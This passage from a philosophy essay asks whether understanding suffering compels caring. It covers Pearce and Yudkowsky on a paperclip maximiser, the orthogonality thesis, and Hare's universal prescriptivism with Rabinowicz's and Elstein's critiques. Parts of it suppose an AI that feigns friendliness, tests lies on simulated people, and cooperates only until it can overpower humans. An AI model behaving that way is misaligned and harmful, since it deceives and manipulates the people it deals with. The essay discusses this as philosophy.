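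Pearce replies "Maybe so!" to the charge that he has mistaken a feature of his own mind for a feature of all minds. But he thinks that unless he is very unusual, his pleasure and pain reveal what is valuable in the world. Cows and other humans presumably dislike pain as he does, but their brains evolved under pressures similar to those that shaped his, so their agreement is weak evidence about a machine that an engineer designed to count paperclips.

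Yudkowsky's explanation also has a weakness, because it assumes that the feeling of happiness is only an instruction that the brain cannot recognise as one. Many philosophers would reject this. He anticipates the objection and says that someone who doesn't know why happiness feels so compelling shouldn't be confident that it would compel everybody. That seems fair, but it only gives a reason to doubt Pearce's view and doesn't show that it is wrong.

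### What if the model itself suffers?

A commenter called Kawoomba gave a different argument that suffering would occur in the machine. If the maximiser models a person accurately enough, part of its program will work just as the person's mind does. If the person is in pain, and what a mind feels depends on how it works, then that part of the program is in pain too. We say that a human is in pain even though only part of the brain produces the pain, so why not say the same of the maximiser?

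One reply is that accurately predicting a mind does not require a working copy of it. Goodstein sequences, which are lists of whole numbers generated by a simple rule, illustrate this. Many of them climb to enormous values, but mathematicians have proved that they all eventually reach zero. For some small starting numbers, a program that computed the sequence step by step would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, while one that just printed "0" would give the same final value immediately. The maximiser may similarly be able to predict that a burned man will scream without going through anything like what he goes through.

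But people are harder to summarise than Goodstein sequences, and for some purposes the machine might have to run something close to a copy of one. The same reply concedes that some of the maximiser's models would quite likely be conscious. The machine has no reason to avoid this. To find the reassuring lie in the worked example, it might test ten thousand lies on ten thousand simulated townspeople, many of whom would be terrified.

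Another commenter in *Decision Theory FAQ* points out that the simulated people's terror would not stop the machine, because they do not control its planning or its motors. Even if the machine also understood that causing suffering is wrong, this would not change its behaviour, just as painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock would not make it swerve around someone's head. Similarly, a large company could have a miserable complaints department and keep selling the same product, as long as nobody in the department has a say in what the company sells.

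The pain in the model makes a difference only if it affects the rule that chooses plans. A commenter called shminux said that if he were designing a maximiser, he would isolate the model from that rule, as a programmer runs untrusted software in a "sandbox". He thought that psychopaths isolate their models of other people in much the same way. Pearce must then say either that no sandbox would be secure, or that a mind inside one does not give the machine a real first-person representation.

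Shminux assumed that Pearce would say the second, and it fits Pearce's view that a mind must be unified to understand anything fully. But Pearce's benevolent superintelligence would also need some separation between its pain and its planning, or the cows' panic would paralyse it. An engineer who could build that separation for a benevolent machine would know much of what was needed to build it for a paperclip maximiser.

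### Mary and what prediction leaves out

Another commenter, whowhowho, doubted that the maximiser would really understand pain, because it might learn that a certain stimulus produces a certain response without learning that pain *hurts*.

The philosopher Frank Jackson raised a similar question about colour in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from books and a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including how light affects the retina and what happens in the brain when someone says "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Most people think she learns what it is like to see red. If she does, the physical facts seem to leave out some facts about experience. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument.

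Jackson later changed his mind about the Mary argument. Some philosophers say that Mary gains only abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it without instruments. Others say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Several LessWrong commenters thought her surprise shows only that humans cannot put their own brains into a new state by reading about it. A robot Mary who could rewire herself would have produced the experience in advance, so the tomato would not surprise her.

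In a version of the thought experiment about pain, Mary has never felt pain but has learned from books which nerves fire, what people shout, and how much they would pay to make it stop. Yudkowsky says that a maximiser in her position would have nothing left to understand, because nothing about happiness or pain would ever surprise it. Pearce could reply that it would never be surprised because it would never feel either.

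Even if Pearce is right that the machine lacks a piece of knowledge, it is not obvious that it would make worse decisions. In *Knowing *about* what it is like* (2013), Mary has to decide, before she leaves her room, how she wants to see colours for the first time. There is a chamber designed to ease the transition, and there are studies of people like her, so she can choose rationally without knowing what the experience will be like. The maximiser could choose among its lies in the same way.

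Even if the machine acquired the missing knowledge, it might not care about anyone. Mary doesn't acquire any new goals when she sees the tomato. Pain is a better case for Pearce, because finding out what pain is like seems to involve feeling it, and someone in pain usually wants it to stop. But if Mary finds out by stubbing her toe, she wants her own toe to stop hurting and may still not care about anyone else's pain.

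One commenter distinguished two claims that Pearce's argument treats as one. The first is that knowing everything about a feeling requires having it. The second is that no one can have the feeling without the motive that usually goes with it. Pearce needs both to be true. On the second, the commenter mentioned the philosopher David Lewis's example of "mad pain", which feels exactly like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects. Lewis's madman responds to it by snapping his fingers and thinking about mathematics, and he has no wish to make it stop. Some philosophers deny that this would be pain.

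Pearce supplies some evidence against his own position. He suggests to Yudkowsky that a mind without motivation could feel blissfully happy. He has heard that heroin produces bliss without desire, and he thinks that drugs which block dopamine while stimulating the brain's opioid receptors could separate the two more cleanly. Yudkowsky doubts that they separate that cleanly, because people want more heroin once it wears off. But if Pearce is right, a mind could have a first-person representation of bliss without being moved to produce any, and he would need to explain why agony is different.

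Pearce also objects to the claim that the maximiser *could* imagine pain if it wanted to. Suppose someone building a perpetual motion machine says he could grasp the second law of thermodynamics. If he did grasp it, he would stop building. Likewise, Pearce says, the paperclip maximiser would stop making paperclips if unbearable agony consumed it.

I doubt the comparison works. The inventor wants a machine that runs, and he stops because he learns from the second law that his never will. Agony gives the maximiser no reason to think it will fail to make paperclips. If the agony disabled it, it would have good reason to keep agony out of its planning, as a surgeon has reason not to operate with a migraine.

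Whowhowho suggested another way the maximiser might acquire this knowledge. It wants to be as effective as possible but doesn't know in advance which discoveries will be useful, so it has to investigate everything, including feelings, and it might learn something that changes its goal. Others replied that new information usually changes an agent's view of how to reach its goal rather than the goal itself. A traveller who learns that a bridge is out changes her route but still wants to get home. If the maximiser expected some kinds of learning to change its goal, it could try to build a more stable successor first. This might fail, since keeping a self-modifying machine's goals stable is an unsolved problem. But a machine that lost interest in paperclips by accident could end up caring about anything, and another commenter saw no reason to expect it to settle on something humans would like.

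### Modelling others with one's own mind

In 2019, Gordon Worley objected that Pearce takes shared machinery for granted. That machinery would connect a model of suffering to a motive to act on it. If Pearce's superintelligence represented your burned hand with the same parts it uses for its own hand, your pain could affect its planning.

Algekalipso, who replied to him, added that a machine without feelings could not explore kinds of experience that evolution has never used. This would be a serious handicap for a scientist of consciousness, but it would matter to a paperclip maximiser only if those experiences were useful for making paperclips.

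Yudkowsky had made the point about machinery more fully ten years earlier in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He argues that a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch in a lifetime. Humans get around this by using their own similar brains. To predict what someone will do, you put your brain into something like the state of theirs and see how it responds. Yudkowsky calls this empathy. He uses "sympathy" for a further response, such as wincing when the other person winces, which gives you a stake in how they feel.

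Yudkowsky thinks sympathy probably began with relatives. A mother who smiles when her baby smiles will help it in many situations, so mothers did not have to evolve a concept of what the baby wants. Their brains could already imitate other minds, and only a small change was needed to make them share those minds' feelings. The same tendency later helped people keep allies. This is plausible, but Yudkowsky gives little evidence for it, and he relies on mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells explain about human empathy.

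If the story is right, sharing mental machinery is not enough to make even humans care about each other. Yudkowsky notes that people can also kill designated enemies without a qualm, although those enemies have similar brains. Ruth presumably used her own mind to work out when Daniel would be least likely to contest the notice. Going from predicting people to caring about them takes a second adaptation, which evolved for separate reasons and which people can apparently switch off.

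An AI might not need the first adaptation either. A human brain cannot reassign its visual areas to hearing in the dark, but a computer can move its resources from one program to another almost at once. So a machine predicting a human could run a separate model, with different algorithms if they worked better, and keep the results away from its own goals. Yudkowsky writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes". A paperclip maximiser might still learn to smile when it made paperclips, if smiling helped it manipulate people who thought it was their friend.

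Even so, its behaviour might be decent for a long time. Yudkowsky thinks that aliens without sympathy might trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisal. A reader commenting on *Sympathetic Minds* says that a maximiser too weak to overpower humans would work with them, and both sides would benefit. Likewise, the machine in the worked example chooses plan B because the risk of resistance is 20 per cent. A kind person would choose the same plan, but the machine will abandon it once it finds a lie that lowers that risk enough.

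### Could any argument convince every mind?

Pearce relies on an experience to change the machine's goal. Even a very good argument might not change it, if Yudkowsky is right. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he claims that for any argument there is a possible mind that would not accept it.

His first reason is numerical. A programmer could specify about two to the power of a trillion minds in a trillion bits. A claim about all of them therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has a certain property has that many chances to be true. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a claim can hold across any number of cases. There are infinitely many even numbers, and each is divisible by two. If something about understanding suffering made indifference impossible, adding more minds would not produce an exception.

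His second reason is better, because it describes how to build a mind that the argument doesn't convince. Suppose a machine hears a persuasive argument, and one of its transistors signals assent by putting out +3 volts. We could build an almost identical machine with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second machine has heard the same argument and does not assent. To insist that the argument must still convince it, we would have to imagine that a little blue woman, whom nobody built, appears and strangles the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an argument compels a mind depends on the mind.

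Pearce could say that the grey man has damaged the machine's understanding. This objection is plausible if the grey man interferes with the world model, because the machine will then make mistakes about people. But if he sits between the world model and the rule for choosing plans, the machine will predict people as well as before. The paperclip maximiser doesn't need a grey man, because its rule never took suffering into account.

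Yudkowsky extends the point to beliefs about ordinary facts. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. But another mind could start with assumptions about the barrel under which each red ball drawn makes the next less likely to be red, apply the laws of probability correctly, and arrive at 2/7.

Even scientific arguments cannot convince every possible mind. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* uses this to reassure people who fear that morality would be a matter of opinion if some minds could reject it. Some minds could also reject arithmetic, which is not a matter of opinion.

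Yudkowsky thinks that moral claims can be true. He thinks it is true that a universe full of happiness is better than one full of paperclips, and that a paperclip maximiser could work out that this is true in his sense of "better". But the maximiser would still choose the universe with more paperclips. On this view, the machine and Yudkowsky could share every belief, including every moral belief, and never agree about what to do. Pearce, by contrast, expects the minds he describes to agree because they know the same things.

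However, arithmetic and morality do seem to differ. A LessWrong commenter imagines a mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a drink is poisonous, and concludes that it should therefore drink it. Such a mind would soon die. Minds that reason badly about arithmetic or poison tend to fail at whatever they are trying to do, so we should expect successful minds to reason alike about these things. But the paperclip maximiser can ignore suffering and still succeed at making paperclips, unless the people who suffer can stop it.

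### Whether anyone would build one

If these arguments succeed, a mind could understand suffering well enough to predict and manipulate people without caring about it. That possibility would refute the claim that all minds with such an understanding must be benevolent, but it would not establish how likely the first superintelligence, or a later one, is to be like this.

Engineers don't pick minds at random, so the share of possible minds that would be unmoved by suffering doesn't tell us how likely they are to build one. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, but nearly all the books in a library make sense because people wrote them on purpose. Engineers might choose to build machines that represent themselves and others with the same parts, and researchers have tried training language models towards this. Or they might copy human brains closely enough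 to reproduce something like sympathy.

If superintelligence comes from our biological descendants, as Pearce expects, it might well keep some of the emotional responses that make people wince at others' suffering. That would make moral convergence more plausible, though humans have these responses and still built slaughterhouses.

Yudkowsky expects the opposite from machines that people design from scratch. He says "simple AI designs yield Lovecraftian horrors", because a rule that counts something is easier to write than one that captures what people care about. This is a claim about engineering, and it could be false even if every step of his reply to Pearce is right. Perhaps simple designs would never become very intelligent, and the designs that did would absorb human concerns from whatever they learned from. But they might equally gain only a detailed knowledge of those concerns, and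 use it as Ruth used her knowledge of Daniel.

The orthogonality thesis is modest if it says only that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. In a debate that Caplan (2016) records on his blog, Yudkowsky takes the thesis to include several claims, among them that "AIs are not automatically nice" and that moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, is false. Bryan Caplan, an economist sceptical of Yudkowsky's fears, agrees that AIs are not automatically nice. He finds the other claims too full of jargon to say whether he agrees with them, and assumes that they all mean roughly the same thing. But rejecting internalism is not quite the same as denying that AIs are automatically nice. Someone could accept internalism and still think that a paperclip maximiser would not be nice, because it would never make moral judgements.

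## R. M. Hare: imagining oneself in another's place as a source of new preferences

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) was an extreme internalist. He thought that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something wants to do it more than she wants anything that conflicts with it. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he added that a person who fully knows, by imagining herself in someone else's place, what that person prefers acquires an equally strong preference of her own. From these claims and a third about consistency, he argued that all fully informed people who make a moral judgement about a case must make the same one. Unlike Pearce, who relied on shared pain to move people, Hare relied mainly on the meanings of the words "ought" and "I".

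### What "ought" commits a person to

For Hare, "You ought to visit your mother" is a prescription, since it entails the command "Visit your mother". He thinks that if you assent to a command addressed to yourself, you want to carry it out and, if you can, intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the obvious objection that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. Hare's early reply was that such people either cannot bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. On this view, when Ruth failed to ring the letting agent, either she was psychologically unable to or she never fully meant it when she agreed that Daniel should stay. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, quotes Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's remark that, as far as she knows, Hare is the only philosopher who holds so strong a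 thesis.

Hare also held that moral judgements are universalizable. If you make a moral judgement about a situation, you must make the same judgement about any other that differs only in who occupies which role. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he illustrated this with debtors. Suppose Ben has lent money to Ann and borrowed money from Carla, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. Ben can decide to put Ann in prison without contradicting himself. But if he says he *ought* to, he must also accept that Carla ought to put him in prison, which he is unlikely to want. The argument is just as strong if Ben owes nobody anything, because he must still accept "Let me go to prison if I am ever in Ann's situation".

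A sufficiently devoted believer in harsh treatment for debtors could accept being treated that way himself if he were in debt. Hare called such people fanatics, and in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he admitted that his argument could not persuade them. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Logic, Facts and Representation* (1993), the main change in *Moral Thinking* is that it no longer leaves room for moral disagreement that rests on no mistake of logic or fact.

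Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, a Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, presents the later result as the claim that any two archangels who judge the same case will agree. An archangel, in Hare's sense, is an imagined being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and with no human weaknesses such as partiality to itself. Hare did not think there were moral facts for archangels to discover. He called a moral judgement objective if any rational thinker who knew the non-moral facts would have to agree with it. He was therefore an anti-realist who expected complete agreement, and he did not base that expectation on archangels having similar temperaments.

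### Acquiring another person's preference

A motorist wants to move someone's bicycle so that he can park, and the cyclist would mildly prefer that it stay where it is. Hare first imagines that the bicycle belongs to the motorist. Moving it is a nuisance, but not parking would be a greater one, so he moves it. Hare thinks the motorist can settle the original case in the same way. Once he fully knows how the cyclist feels, he has his own preference against moving the bicycle, and he can weigh it against his preference for parking.

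The principle behind this is that if you fully know what you would prefer in a hypothetical situation, you now have an equally strong preference about that situation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named it Conditional Reflection. To apply it, the motorist has to imagine having the cyclist's body, character, beliefs and desires as well as his bicycle. This rules out Ruth's mistake of imagining that she lost a flat but kept her own savings and her sister's spare room. In the terms used for Hume and Smith, Hare requires a simulation of the mind, not just the scenario.

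Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, explains how Hare reaches the principle by starting from suffering. Someone who is suffering knows that she is and wants it to stop. Someone who knows that she would suffer in a certain situation wants, now, not to suffer if she is ever in it. Hare then extends this from suffering to all preferences. He also claims that "I" is "not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". On his view, when you think of a possible person as yourself, you already side with that person's preferences, much as you side with your future self when you book a dentist's appointment.

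If this is right, the motivation step is true because of what the words mean. Hume's theory is no obstacle to it, since the simulator acquires a preference along with the knowledge. Rønnow-Rasmussen stresses that this preference is a real, present desire about a hypothetical case. Ruth, who fully knows how much Daniel wants to keep his flat, now wants not to lose the flat *if she is ever exactly in Daniel's position*. It doesn't follow that she has the preference Pearce hoped for, which is that Daniel keep it.

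The principle also risks the same circularity as McDowell's position. Hare says that nobody can know the extent and quality of another's suffering without having an equal motivation about being in that person's place, so he can dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that the person's knowledge is incomplete.

### The cyclist and the two students

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, works through a case with three people. He has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, but they haven't fixed a time. The department's secretary rings to say that the students have arrived and are waiting. The weather is beautiful and Rabinowicz would much rather cycle in than drive. The students dislike waiting and would rather he drove. He supposes that the strength of his preference for cycling is +4, that John's against it is −3 and that Mary's is −2. (Hare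 more or less takes for granted that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, which is highly contentious, and Rabinowicz grants it for the sake of argument.)

Rabinowicz imagines being in John's place, with John's desires, and then in Mary's. By Conditional Reflection, he ends up with three preferences of his own:

| Situation | His preference about cycling |
|---|---|
| He is himself | +4 |
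| He is in John's place | −3 |
| He is in Mary's place | −2 |

Hare thinks he should now settle the matter as he settles other conflicts among his own desires. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he should take the car. Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, giving equally strong ones equal weight, so they would add up the same three numbers and reach the same answer. Hare concludes that anyone who thinks morally, knows the facts and makes no mistakes will judge as a preference utilitarian would.

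The difficulty is that the three preferences don't conflict. A woman who wants her umbrella if it rains and her sunglasses if it's sunny has nothing to weigh up once she sees the sun. Likewise, Rabinowicz prefers not to cycle in the situations where he is in John's or Mary's place, but he isn't in either. If he cycles to the office, he gets what he wants in the actual situation and frustrates nothing he wants in the other two. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem and credits G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson with pointing out the gap.

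Because of the same gap, Ruth can acquire every preference that Conditional Reflection requires, at full strength, and still evict Daniel without acting against any of them.

Hare's answer for cases with two people relies on universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement prescribe the same thing whichever place the judge occupies. The motorist therefore tries to extend his preference for moving the bicycle to the situation in which he is the cyclist. There it conflicts with the preference he acquired by imagining himself as the cyclist. If his original preference is stronger, he can prescribe moving the bicycle in both situations. If it is weaker, he extends the acquired preference instead. Elstein thinks Schueler overlooked this step and so accused Hare of comparing a preference about the actual case with one about an imagined case, when both concern the imagined case.

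With three people, however, the method gives the wrong answer. Rabinowicz extends his +4 to the situation in which he is John, where it outweighs the −3, and to the situation in which he is Mary, where it outweighs the −2. He can therefore prescribe cycling in all three situations, although the students' objections together outweigh his preference. Each objection is weighed against his preference in a separate situation, so the objections are never added together, and he could still cycle if a thousand students were waiting, each with an objection of −3.

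Elstein diagnoses the failure a little differently. On his reading, the person deciding compares his own preference with one other person's at a time. Suppose he and a second person each favour an action at +4, and a third opposes it at −5. When he imagines himself in the third person's place, the −5 outweighs his own +4, so he cannot say that he ought to do it. When he imagines himself in the second person's place, both preferences favour the action, so he cannot say that he ought not to. The action is therefore optional, although a utilitarian would add up all three preferences and get +3 in its favour.

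### Repairing the argument

Persson suggested that Rabinowicz should pretend not to know which of the three situations is the actual one, but Hare wanted an argument without pretence. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had earlier worked out another repair, which starts by listing the three preferences as (+4, −3, −2). To make a moral judgement, Rabinowicz needs a list with the same number in every place, (x, x, x). He should choose the x that changes his existing preferences as little as possible, just as a sensible person who learns something new changes her other beliefs no more than she has to.

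If we measure the size of the change as we measure ordinary distance in space, we square the change in each preference, add the squares and take the square root of the total. The total before taking the root is

(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)² = 3x² + 2x + 29

which is smallest when x = −1/3. This is the average of the three preferences. The average always minimises this distance, which mathematicians call Euclidean, and it is negative whenever the sum is negative. So Rabinowicz should take the car, as a utilitarian would tell him to.

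We could also measure the total change by adding up the individual changes without squaring them. Rabinowicz calls this the city-block distance, because it is how far you would walk between two points in a town laid out as a grid. Suppose the initial preferences are (+6, 0, −3). The average is +1, so on the Euclidean measure the person deciding should end up mildly in favour. On the city-block measure she should end up indifferent, at 0, because moving all three preferences to the middle value requires the smallest total change. She would still end up at 0 if the first preference were +600. A third option is to minimise the largest single change, which would put her halfway between the two extremes.

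Rabinowicz works out the (+6, 0, −3) case, and the same arithmetic gives the rest of this table:

| Initial preferences | Euclidean | City-block | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −3, −2 | −1/3 | −2 | +1/2 |
| +6, 0, −3 | +1 | 0 | +1 1/2 |
| +6, −1, −3 | +2/3 | −1 | +1 1/2 |

On the third measure, Rabinowicz should cycle after all. In the bottom row, the first two measures give opposite answers. With an odd number of people who all have some preference, the city-block measure always gives the answer the majority prefers, however strongly the minority feels. All three measures are impartial, since none depends on who has which preference. Three archangels could therefore know everything about John and Mary, acquire the same preferences, treat everybody alike, and still disagree about whether to cycle because they used different measures. Hare's result depends on a choice of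 measure that his premises about "ought" and "I" don't settle.

Rabinowicz finds it puzzling that the Euclidean measure leads to utilitarianism. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, which seems to reflect a concern that nobody's preference should lose out by too much, but utilitarians care only about the total. He says he wishes he knew the answer. Elstein suggests that we already use the average when our own desires conflict, by giving a very strong desire proportionately more weight, so the Euclidean measure extends to several people what each of us does alone. That may be so, but Hare was trying to prove that we should treat a conflict between people like a conflict within one person, so his argument can't assume it.

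It is also unclear why the change in preferences should be small. Giving up a belief means giving up something you take to be true, so it makes sense to give up as few beliefs as possible. Rabinowicz doubts that anything similar holds for preferences, unless having a preference means believing that its object is valuable. The best other reason he offers for keeping the change small is that large changes may be harder to bring about.

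Rabinowicz has come to prefer a repair that Elstein suggested to him. He extends all three preferences at once, so that each applies in all three situations, before looking for one uniform preference. In the actual situation he now has +4 in favour of cycling, −3 against it because of how he would feel in John's place, and −2 against it because of how he would feel in Mary's. These preferences conflict because they concern the same bicycle ride. He adds them up and gets −1, as he does in the other two situations. This keeps Hare's idea that a conflict between people becomes a conflict within one person, and it needs no measure of distance.

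It does need a reason for extending each preference separately. Rabinowicz cannot hold both that he ought to cycle, all things considered, and that he ought not to. So the extended preferences must be *pro tanto* judgements, which count for or against an action without settling the matter. Hare never discussed such judgements, and Rabinowicz admits he doesn't know what justifies moving from a preference about John's situation to a pro tanto judgement about every situation. Elstein answers that counting a preference as a moral reason already extends it, since a reason that held in only one of several identical situations would not be a moral reason.

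That seems right about moral reasons, but it leaves open why a person must count every preference as one, or weigh it only by its strength. Thomas Nagel raises a similar doubt in *Moral Thinking*, a review in the London Review of Books. He argues that the step from what you want to happen universally to what you are prepared to prescribe universally "is not a logical one". You could instead ask what anyone in the situation would have reason to do, and some answers allow people to give extra weight to their own concerns. Martin, for example, could prescribe that anyone who has to choose between his mother's carer and a tenant should put his mother first. This principle names no individuals, and Martin can accept it even for the case in which he is the tenant and would hate the result. Hare would count Martin's loyalty only as one more preference, weighted by its strength. But Martin hasn't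 misunderstood the word "ought", and he may know exactly how Daniel feels.

### Imagining being a sadist

Conditional Reflection has a problem of its own even if the rest of the argument works. If you were a sadist, you would want to hurt people. But Rabinowicz points out that you can know this without now preferring that you hurt people if you become one. You don't endorse the imagined preference because you now consider it corrupt, and most people would hope that somebody would stop them if they became sadists.

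Hare has to explain how people who aren't sadists can understand a sadist without taking his side. This differs from Pearce's problem, which was to explain how a sadist could understand his victim without wanting to help.

In one of Elstein's less lurid cases, you would want heroin if you were a willing heroin addict. In another, you would want to eat a lot of crisps if you falsely believed they were healthy. You can know both things without wanting heroin or crisps for yourself in those circumstances. In a third case, you imagine preferring strawberry ice cream to chocolate but mixing up the tubs. You would then reach for the chocolate, but you now want to get the strawberry in that situation, because you know about the mistake.

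Elstein concludes that calling an imagined person "I" commits you to caring about that person's interests. Since people's preferences are usually a good guide to their interests, you adopt those preferences, correcting any that you have a positive reason to think mistaken. The argument then supports a utilitarianism based on what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. It leaves out external preferences, which concern things other than one's own life. For example, someone who cares passionately about Venice wants it to survive even if he will never hear what becomes of it. Elstein thinks you can understand this without wanting Venice to survive in the case where you are that man.

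The restricted principle is more believable than Hare's, but it makes agreement harder to guarantee. Everyone can see that the man with the wrong tub has made a mistake. But suppose Daniel is too proud to accept charity and would rather leave the flat than stay on as a favour. Ruth thinks his pride is a foolish obstacle to his own good, so she corrects for it and prefers to stay if she is ever in his place. Martin thinks the pride is part of Daniel's character, so he adopts Daniel's preference unchanged. Ruth and Martin know the same facts about Daniel and have imagined his life equally well, but they acquire different preferences because they already disagree about what counts as a mistake. If one of them is irrational, showing which would take a theory of rationality that requires more than being consistent and well informed.

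Daskal also defends a restricted version of the argument. Hare regards every prescription as the expression of a preference, so for him Conditional Reflection covers both, but Daskal separates them. He is ambivalent about whether the principle holds for preferences, and has more confidence in a version for prescriptions, where a person can stand back from what she is inclined to prescribe and criticise it. On his version, you have to reflect roughly what the other person would prescribe if she were properly informed about values. Some people have learned to think so little of themselves that they put their own interests last. Daskal holds that someone imagining their position can be required to give those interests more weight than they do.

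He describes the resulting argument as less ambitious than Hare's. It constrains which moral judgements a person can make, but it doesn't lead to utilitarianism without further arguments. Two people could also satisfy the requirement in different ways, because each would reflect their own idea of what it is to be well informed about values. Simulation would then narrow moral disagreement without ending it. This is much less than Hare promised, but it may be about as much as such an argument can achieve.

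### Who is it that one imagines being?

The philosopher Zeno Vendler denied the assumption made so far, that being in John's place is a different situation from the actual one. He argued that when you imagine being Fidel Castro, you represent Castro's experiences rather than move some inner self into his body. He agreed with Hume that none of these experiences is an experience of an "I", and he held that the "I" is an empty frame that can hold any content. So, he concluded, you are still thinking about the actual world, with Castro in it, but from a different perspective.

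If Vendler is right, the No-Conflict Problem disappears. Rabinowicz forms one preference from John's perspective and another from his own, and the two conflict because they are about the same bicycle ride on the same morning.

Rabinowicz replies that Vendler's solution creates a worse problem than the one it removes. Conditional Reflection expresses self-concern: you care what happens to you in situations you may never be in, so you side with the preferences you would have there. But self-concern is presumably concern for the particular person you are. If imagining John's perspective only involves representing John, and not imagining *yourself* in any situation, self-concern gives you no reason to side with him. You would know what John wants, as Ruth knows what Daniel wants, but your own preferences wouldn't change.

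Hare therefore seems unable to derive conflicting preferences from self-concern. If the imagined situations are distinct from the actual one, self-concern may apply to them, but the preferences it produces don't conflict. If they are only new perspectives on the actual situation, the preferences would conflict, but self-concern wouldn't produce them.

Elstein thinks Hare can avoid the choice by distinguishing worlds from *centred* worlds. A centred world is a world together with a location in it. Two maps of a town might be identical except for the position of the "You are here" sticker. They depict the same town, but you learn different things from them. Similarly, the one actual world, with Rabinowicz on his bicycle and John in the corridor, can be centred on either of them. Elstein suggests that Conditional Reflection and universalizability both concern centred worlds. If so, there are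 several situations, as Hare says, even though there is only one world, as Vendler says.

This gives the acquired preferences an object, but it is less clear that it answers Rabinowicz's question about self-concern. When you dread tomorrow's visit to the dentist, you care about a world centred on you. Rabinowicz doubted that the same concern extends to a world centred on John. Hare insisted that it must, because he thought that "I might be Napoleon" describes a real possibility. He even allowed that one could consider being a stove or a mountain, although there would be no point, since nobody can care what happens to them once they are a stove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a doubt about this. If being Napoleon were a possible situation like any other, it is hard to see how logic could dictate anyone's attitude towards it. People can usually take any attitude towards a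 possible situation, so someone could imagine being Napoleon and still hope that Napoleon loses.

### Fanatics

*Moral Thinking* was meant to close a loophole that Hare had left fanatics in 1963. Hare now argued that an ideal is only a preference about how everyone should live, and should be weighted by its strength. A fanatic who fully imagined his victims' lives would acquire their preferences, which would outweigh his ideal unless it exceeded their combined strength. Insisting on the ideal anyway, merely because it was his, would be a form of egoism.

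This secures agreement, but it has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose a fanatic wants a gay man to go to prison, with a strength of +10, and the man's preference against it is −9. If Conditional Reflection applies to every preference, everyone who considers the case ends up with a net preference of +1 for prison. The fanatic, the bystanders and the victim himself must then all agree that the man ought to go to prison. Three fanatics with preferences of +5 each would together also outweigh the victim's preference, by 15 to 9.

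Elstein's restriction prevents this, since a preference about how other people should live is external and nobody who imagines being a fanatic has to adopt it. Each of the three allies now sets only his own +5 against the victim's −9 and gets −4, so he must leave the man alone. Elstein adds that a fanatic will rarely have a preference as strong as +10 when the victim's is −9. He thinks we can compare people's preferences only if we assume that each person's preferences have the same total strength, so that a preference's strength depends on its importance in that person's life. Staying out of prison is among most people's strongest preferences. The fanatic would have to care more about imprisoning this man than about nearly anything else in his own life, and even then he could justify imprisoning only one person.

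But the restriction also brings disagreement back. The fanatic has his +10 preference without having to imagine anyone, so he still weighs it against the victim's −9 and gets +1. A bystander who doesn't share that preference, and has no duty to adopt it, gets −9. They agree on all the facts and have both followed the rules. Hare anticipated this when discussing Gibbard's proposal to exclude external preferences. He considered a man prepared to prescribe his own imprisonment if he were gay, and wrote that "we cannot argue with him" and that the man could not argue with us either. Hare's argument therefore guarantees agreement only without the restriction, and then it can require a victim to endorse his own persecution.

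### Declining to make moral judgements

The amoralist can escape Hare's argument more easily than the fanatic, because he never says "ought". Hare accepted that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements, and he thought this preserved human freedom. The archangels' agreement likewise depends on their making moral judgements. Sobel notes that nothing in the idea of an archangel implies that he makes them on every subject, or on any. An archangel could know everything about everyone's suffering and have no opinion about what anyone ought to do, in which case he would not disagree with anyone.

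Such an archangel would still satisfy Conditional Reflection. He would want not to be hurt if he were in your place, exactly as strongly as you want not to be hurt. But this preference alone wouldn't make him hesitate to hurt you, because it concerns a situation he isn't in (the No-Conflict Problem). For it to give him a reason to spare you, he would have to look for a prescription he could accept in every position, and only someone making a moral judgement has to do that. In Hare's theory, then, simulating other people produces the preferences, but only someone already committed to judging morally has to take them into account.

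Sobel doubts that the premises about "ought" and "I" are true by virtue of meaning. Elstein objects that even if they are, universalizability may be only part of what "moral" means, in which case someone could "shmoralise" instead. He could guide his life by judgements that resemble moral ones but don't have to be universal, and Hare would have given him no reason to switch to moral ones. Elstein therefore replaces Hare's point about meaning with a Kantian argument that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to universal principles. If you think that a difference between two people matters to what they should do, you rely on some principle according to which it matters. That principle needs support too, and Elstein argues that the most basic principles cannot depend on who any particular person is.

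Suppose he is right, and nobody who acts for reasons can avoid universal principles. "Maximise the number of paperclips" is a universal principle, because it mentions no individuals. A machine that followed it would apply it in every position, even one in which the machine itself was melted down for wire. The paperclip maximiser would be a perfect fanatic, with no interests of its own that could conflict with its ideal. Conditional Reflection would have to restrain it by giving it preferences about being in a human's place. But Hare derived those preferences from the concern that each of us has for whoever we call "I", and a machine that values only paperclips has no such concern, even for itself.

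## Psychopathy and mirror-touch synaesthesia: understanding with and without feeling

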